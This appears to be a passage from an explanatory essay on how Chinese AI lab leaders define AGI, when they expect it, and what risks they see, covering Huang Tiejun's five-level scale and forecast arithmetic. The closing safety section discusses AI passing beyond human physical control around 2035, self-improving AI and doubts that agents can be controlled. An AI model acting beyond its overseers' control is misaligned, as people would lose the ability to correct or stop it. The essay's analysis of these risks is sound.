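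Tang wanted companies to measure "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence for each unit of resources. He said that for anyone trying to raise the upper limit of intelligence, "brute-force scaling is the dumbest way to do ...". Like capability density, his measure is hard to calculate because nobody has a unit of intelligence. It is still a better measure than density because it counts all the resources a developer uses, not just the parameters.

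Tang expected a paradigm shift during 2026 and named continual learning, memory and multimodal models as possible sources. Lin suggested self-learning, in which a model keeps improving from its own experience. Yao thought this was already happening in small ways, and that the obstacle was a lack of imagination, because nobody had agreed on what task would prove that self-learning worked.

In June 2026 Wang Zhongyuan moderated another BAAI panel on foundation models. The speakers included Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor who co-founded ModelBest and helped develop the Densing Law. According to the financial site Barchart, they discussed self-improving AI, multimodal intelligence and world models, which predict how physical surroundings will change. A larger language model would not be enough for any of these, though they could all use all the compute a company can buy.

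## What did they mean by AGI, when did they expect it, and what risks did they see?

Neither Cheng nor Global Times quotes the panelists on what AGI is or when it will arrive, so evidence of their views has to come from other occasions. Zhang has discussed the term at length, Wang Xiaochuan and Yang have given some indication of what they mean by it, and Li Dahai has given hardly any.

### What the speakers said elsewhere

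Zhang's fullest statement comes from a public discussion in Beijing on 23 October 2026, more than two years after the panel. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that September, and its president, Greg Brockman, had written "Welcome to the AGI era." The host asked her guests what stage they thought AI had reached. According to the transcript in 甲子光年's *对话智谱、银河通用、光轮、滴普* (2026), Zhang said that people had been asking him what AGI was ever since he began building large models, and that nobody had ever had a clear, agreed definition. He disagreed with the many Americans who thought the age of AGI had come, and asked how anyone could announce the age of something before saying what it was.

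He didn't think the lack of a definition had held the industry back, and he thought every advance changed what people meant by AGI. Zhang said nobody talks any more about the Turing test, once the best-known standard for machine intelligence, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Wang Jian of Alibaba Cloud had made a similar point at BAAI's conference in June, where, as 贾 reports, he said that aeroplanes flew before people fully understood aerodynamics. But anyone could see whether an aeroplane was in the air, whereas people can't agree on whether AGI has arrived without a definition of it.

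The vagueness also suits Zhipu, which can say it is working toward AGI for as long as nobody can define what would count as reaching it. The company used the term in the title of a 2024 conference talk, *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, and the summit it hosted with Tsinghua University in January 2026 was called AGI-Next, according to ChinaTalk.

Zhang came closer to a standard when the October discussion turned to robots. Sun Dengke, the finance chief of the robot maker 银河通用 (Galbot), argued that a robot doesn't need the most powerful language model, just as a chemical plant may be better off with an experienced engineer than with a top chemist. Zhang replied that this was an argument about cost. He counted tool use as part of intelligence because it is one of the earliest signs of intelligence in human evolution. If cost were no object, he said, everyone would want a single system that was the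 best at both thinking and doing. Such a system would go beyond AGI, and he was happy to call it artificial superintelligence "or anything else". He said the question might not be resolved in their lifetimes.

Wang Xiaochuan's standard for AGI has to be inferred from his September 2024 interview, in which he argued that real intelligence means working out things that nobody has written down. That is a very high bar, since most office workers go for weeks without doing it. He also said that large models needed a definite use, such as a medical adviser, and Baichuan has since concentrated on medicine.

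Baichuan's choice of medicine fits Wang's theory fairly well. A patient's response to treatment is information that no textbook contains, so medicine offers the kind of feedback he thought models needed. But a doctor may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, while a program can check code in seconds, and nobody can let a model try thousands of treatments on one patient. Baichuan's business shows what Wang thought was worth building, which may differ from what he would have accepted as AGI.

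Yang said AGI would cost hundreds of billions of dollars but didn't say how anyone would recognise it. His remark at the panel about AI doing 1% of the work suggests a practical milestone, the point at which models do more of a job than people do, but he was describing when the price war would end, not defining AGI. Li Dahai told 每日经济新闻 in June 2025 that technology doesn't develop in a straight line, and that the industry's attention would naturally move to applications as large models matured into basic infrastructure, a view compatible with any opinion about AGI.

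The Asia Society found in 2026 that Chinese labs define AGI as a system smart enough to do human work. This is probably the closest they come to a common definition, but it leaves open how much human work and whether the system has to actually do it.

### Huang Tiejun's levels

BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, was more specific. He presented a timetable for AGI at the 2024 conference and went through it again in June 2026, when 环球网's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026) reported it. It has five levels above a starting point of zero:

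- **Level 0:** AI's cognition is below that of people. Huang said this stage was over. Its main risk was that people would misuse AI.
- **Level 1:** AI surpasses people in cognition. Huang said this was happening now, and that people could either "lie flat", a Chinese expression for giving up the struggle, or learn to trust AI rationally.
- **Level 2:** AI with a body surpasses people, in about 2035. People can no longer control it physically.
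- **Level 3:** Perception and cognition combine to produce consciousness, which Huang calls the rise of the machines.
- **Level 4:** AI becomes aware of itself, and people may become an inferior species.
- **Level 5:** AI leaves behind human knowledge and the architecture of the brain, and may explore the universe alone.

The "now" in Level 1 is June 2026, and the 2035 date comes from the same restatement, so Huang may have given different dates in 2024.

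The lower levels of the scale describe what AI can do, which people can test at least roughly, while Levels 3 and 4 describe consciousness, for which nobody has an accepted test. The shift to consciousness matters less for risk than Huang's labels suggest, because people lose physical control at Level 2, and a machine that nobody can stop is dangerous whether or not it is conscious.

Level 1 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Huang's talk. He argued that true intelligence can't consist of manipulating symbols apart from the physical world and needs sight, hearing, touch and other senses. Yet he thinks AI is already overtaking people in cognition, mostly with models that learned from text. Perhaps he means that cognition is only one part of intelligence. If so, Level 1 isn't general intelligence, and the first level that might qualify is nine years away.

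### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system that does most office work as well as people do but can't practise medicine without a doctor's help. Whether it counts as AGI depends on the definition and on why it needs that help. It might make mistakes that a good doctor wouldn't, or it might know as much as any doctor but be unable to examine a patient or sign a prescription.

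| Standard | It makes medical mistakes | It lacks only hands and a licence | Date offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can do most intellectual work (the usual rough meaning) | AGI | AGI | None |
| Smart enough to do human work (Chinese labs) | Not AGI, if medicine counts | AGI | None |
| Huang's Level 1 | Not reached | Reached, if it outdoes people and doesn't just match them | Under way in 2026 |
| Huang's Level 2 | Not reached | Not reached | About 2035 |
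| Zhang's single system, best at thinking and doing | Not reached | Not reached | Perhaps not in our lifetimes |

Wang's standard does not clearly settle the question. Office work and medicine mostly involve applying what people already know, so a system could excel at either without working out anything new. It could also prove a new theorem while failing at both.

The word "most" hides a great deal as well. If AI does a share $s$ of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the most that output per person can grow is a factor of

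$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

At Yang's 1%, output rises by about 1%. When AI does half the work, output can at best double, and it can rise a hundredfold only when AI does 99%. Yang's milestone would therefore have a large effect on a software company's prices but a fairly modest one on the economy. Someone who expects AGI to transform the economy is waiting for AI to do the last few per cent of the work, and should give a much later date than someone waiting for it to do "most".

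Zhao Jiehui heads the business software company 滴普科技, which has more than 400 large corporate customers. He said at the October discussion that these customers' employees now use AI and have more time to slack off, but the companies are no more efficient. He blamed this on the fact that general models don't have access to knowledge that companies keep to themselves. He sells software that organises such knowledge, so he has a commercial interest in this explanation. His observation is still a useful check on the labs' definition, because a model can be smart enough to do a job for years before a company manages to use it for that job.

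### The dates

In December 2025 Wang Xiaochuan expected an age of AGI by 2030. At a discussion with Yang and Zhang in March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads the team behind Xiaomi's MiMo models, said that AGI had already been reached.

Luo's remarks at BAAI's conference three months later help explain what she may have meant. 每日经济新闻 reports that she said the previous generation of models was almost perfect at carrying out clear instructions, and that the best models were now moving on to more abstract work, such as planning experiments and designing the measures for judging them. She thought they still fell short of top researchers mainly in asking valuable questions, and that stronger models and better agent systems were steadily closing that gap.

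If she hadn't changed her mind since March, her standard for AGI didn't require a model to match the best people at deciding what is worth finding out. Wang would probably consider that ability central to intelligence. They could therefore agree on everything today's models can and can't do, and still predict dates for AGI that are years apart.

Yang's date can only be inferred. He told Overseas Unicorn that scale had to grow by two or three orders of magnitude from its level at the start of 2024. If he meant training compute, and it grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the time needed to grow by a factor of $k$ is

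$$t = \frac{\log k}{\log g}.$$

If compute grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years and a thousandfold increase takes 5, which puts AGI between spring 2027 and the end of 2028. If compute only doubles each year, the range is from 2030 to the end of 2033. Yang also thought researchers had to solve other problems first. The calculation is still more informative than most AGI forecasts because it shows what would have to happen for the date to be right.

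Huang's 2035 is later than any of these, but only he was clearly giving a date for a machine with a body. Luo's claim about 2026, Wang's 2030 and Huang's 2035 could all be correct, as dates for three different things.

### Safety

The newspaper reports don't mention safety either, although the panel may well have discussed it.

In May 2024, a little over three weeks before the panel, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. It was one of sixteen companies to sign, alongside OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and the only one of the panel's four. The signatories promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks from their most advanced models, to set limits on those risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it within the limits. Zhang said at the time that advanced technology brings an important responsibility to make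 AI safe.

At a machine learning conference that same month, Zhipu also discussed superalignment, the problem of getting AI that is more capable than people to do what people intend. The commitments are voluntary, and signing them is poor evidence of what a company will do when a safety test threatens to delay a release. Chinese companies later made safety commitments through their own industry body, but it is unclear which of the four joined.

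There is much less evidence for the other three companies. The closest to a position from ModelBest is a remark by its co-founder Liu Zhiyuan at the June 2026 panel on AI that improves itself. According to 每日经济新闻, he compared the present to the industrial revolution, which reached its height when machines began to make machines, and he saw AI that makes AI as the natural next stage. He added that people should remain the outermost driving force. That is a sensible aim, but he didn't say how to achieve it, and by Luo's account the models are catching up in the part of research that would be left to people.

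Huang doubts that people can control AI agents. When someone at the same conference asked him how to limit the risks of agents and ensure that they did good, he said that words such as "control" and "ensure" were unrealistic, and that agents, like people, are black boxes. He expects people to live alongside large numbers of agents, and wants the two to find new ways to agree and cooperate.

The comparison leaves out that people dealing with others they can't read rely on police, locked doors and the fact that nobody is much stronger than everyone else. These protections would stop working against AI in about 2035, when Huang expects it to pass beyond physical control. If he is right, people would need to find out before then which systems deserve trust, and "rational trust" would require some way of looking inside the black box or testing it thoroughly.

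Wang Jian agreed with Huang but was more relaxed. He pointed out that dogs have a far better sense of smell than people, and people have never felt threatened by it. He was right that a machine can beat people at something without replacing them. But people are in charge of dogs because people are better at thinking, and Huang says they are now losing that advantage.

An Bo, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, gave a more practical reason to think people will keep some influence. He believes AI will eventually improve itself, but told the June panel that weaker systems can't do this in a closed environment and depend largely on feedback from outside users. As long as that is true, a developer that wants a better model has to keep letting people use it, and those people can complain or stop using it.
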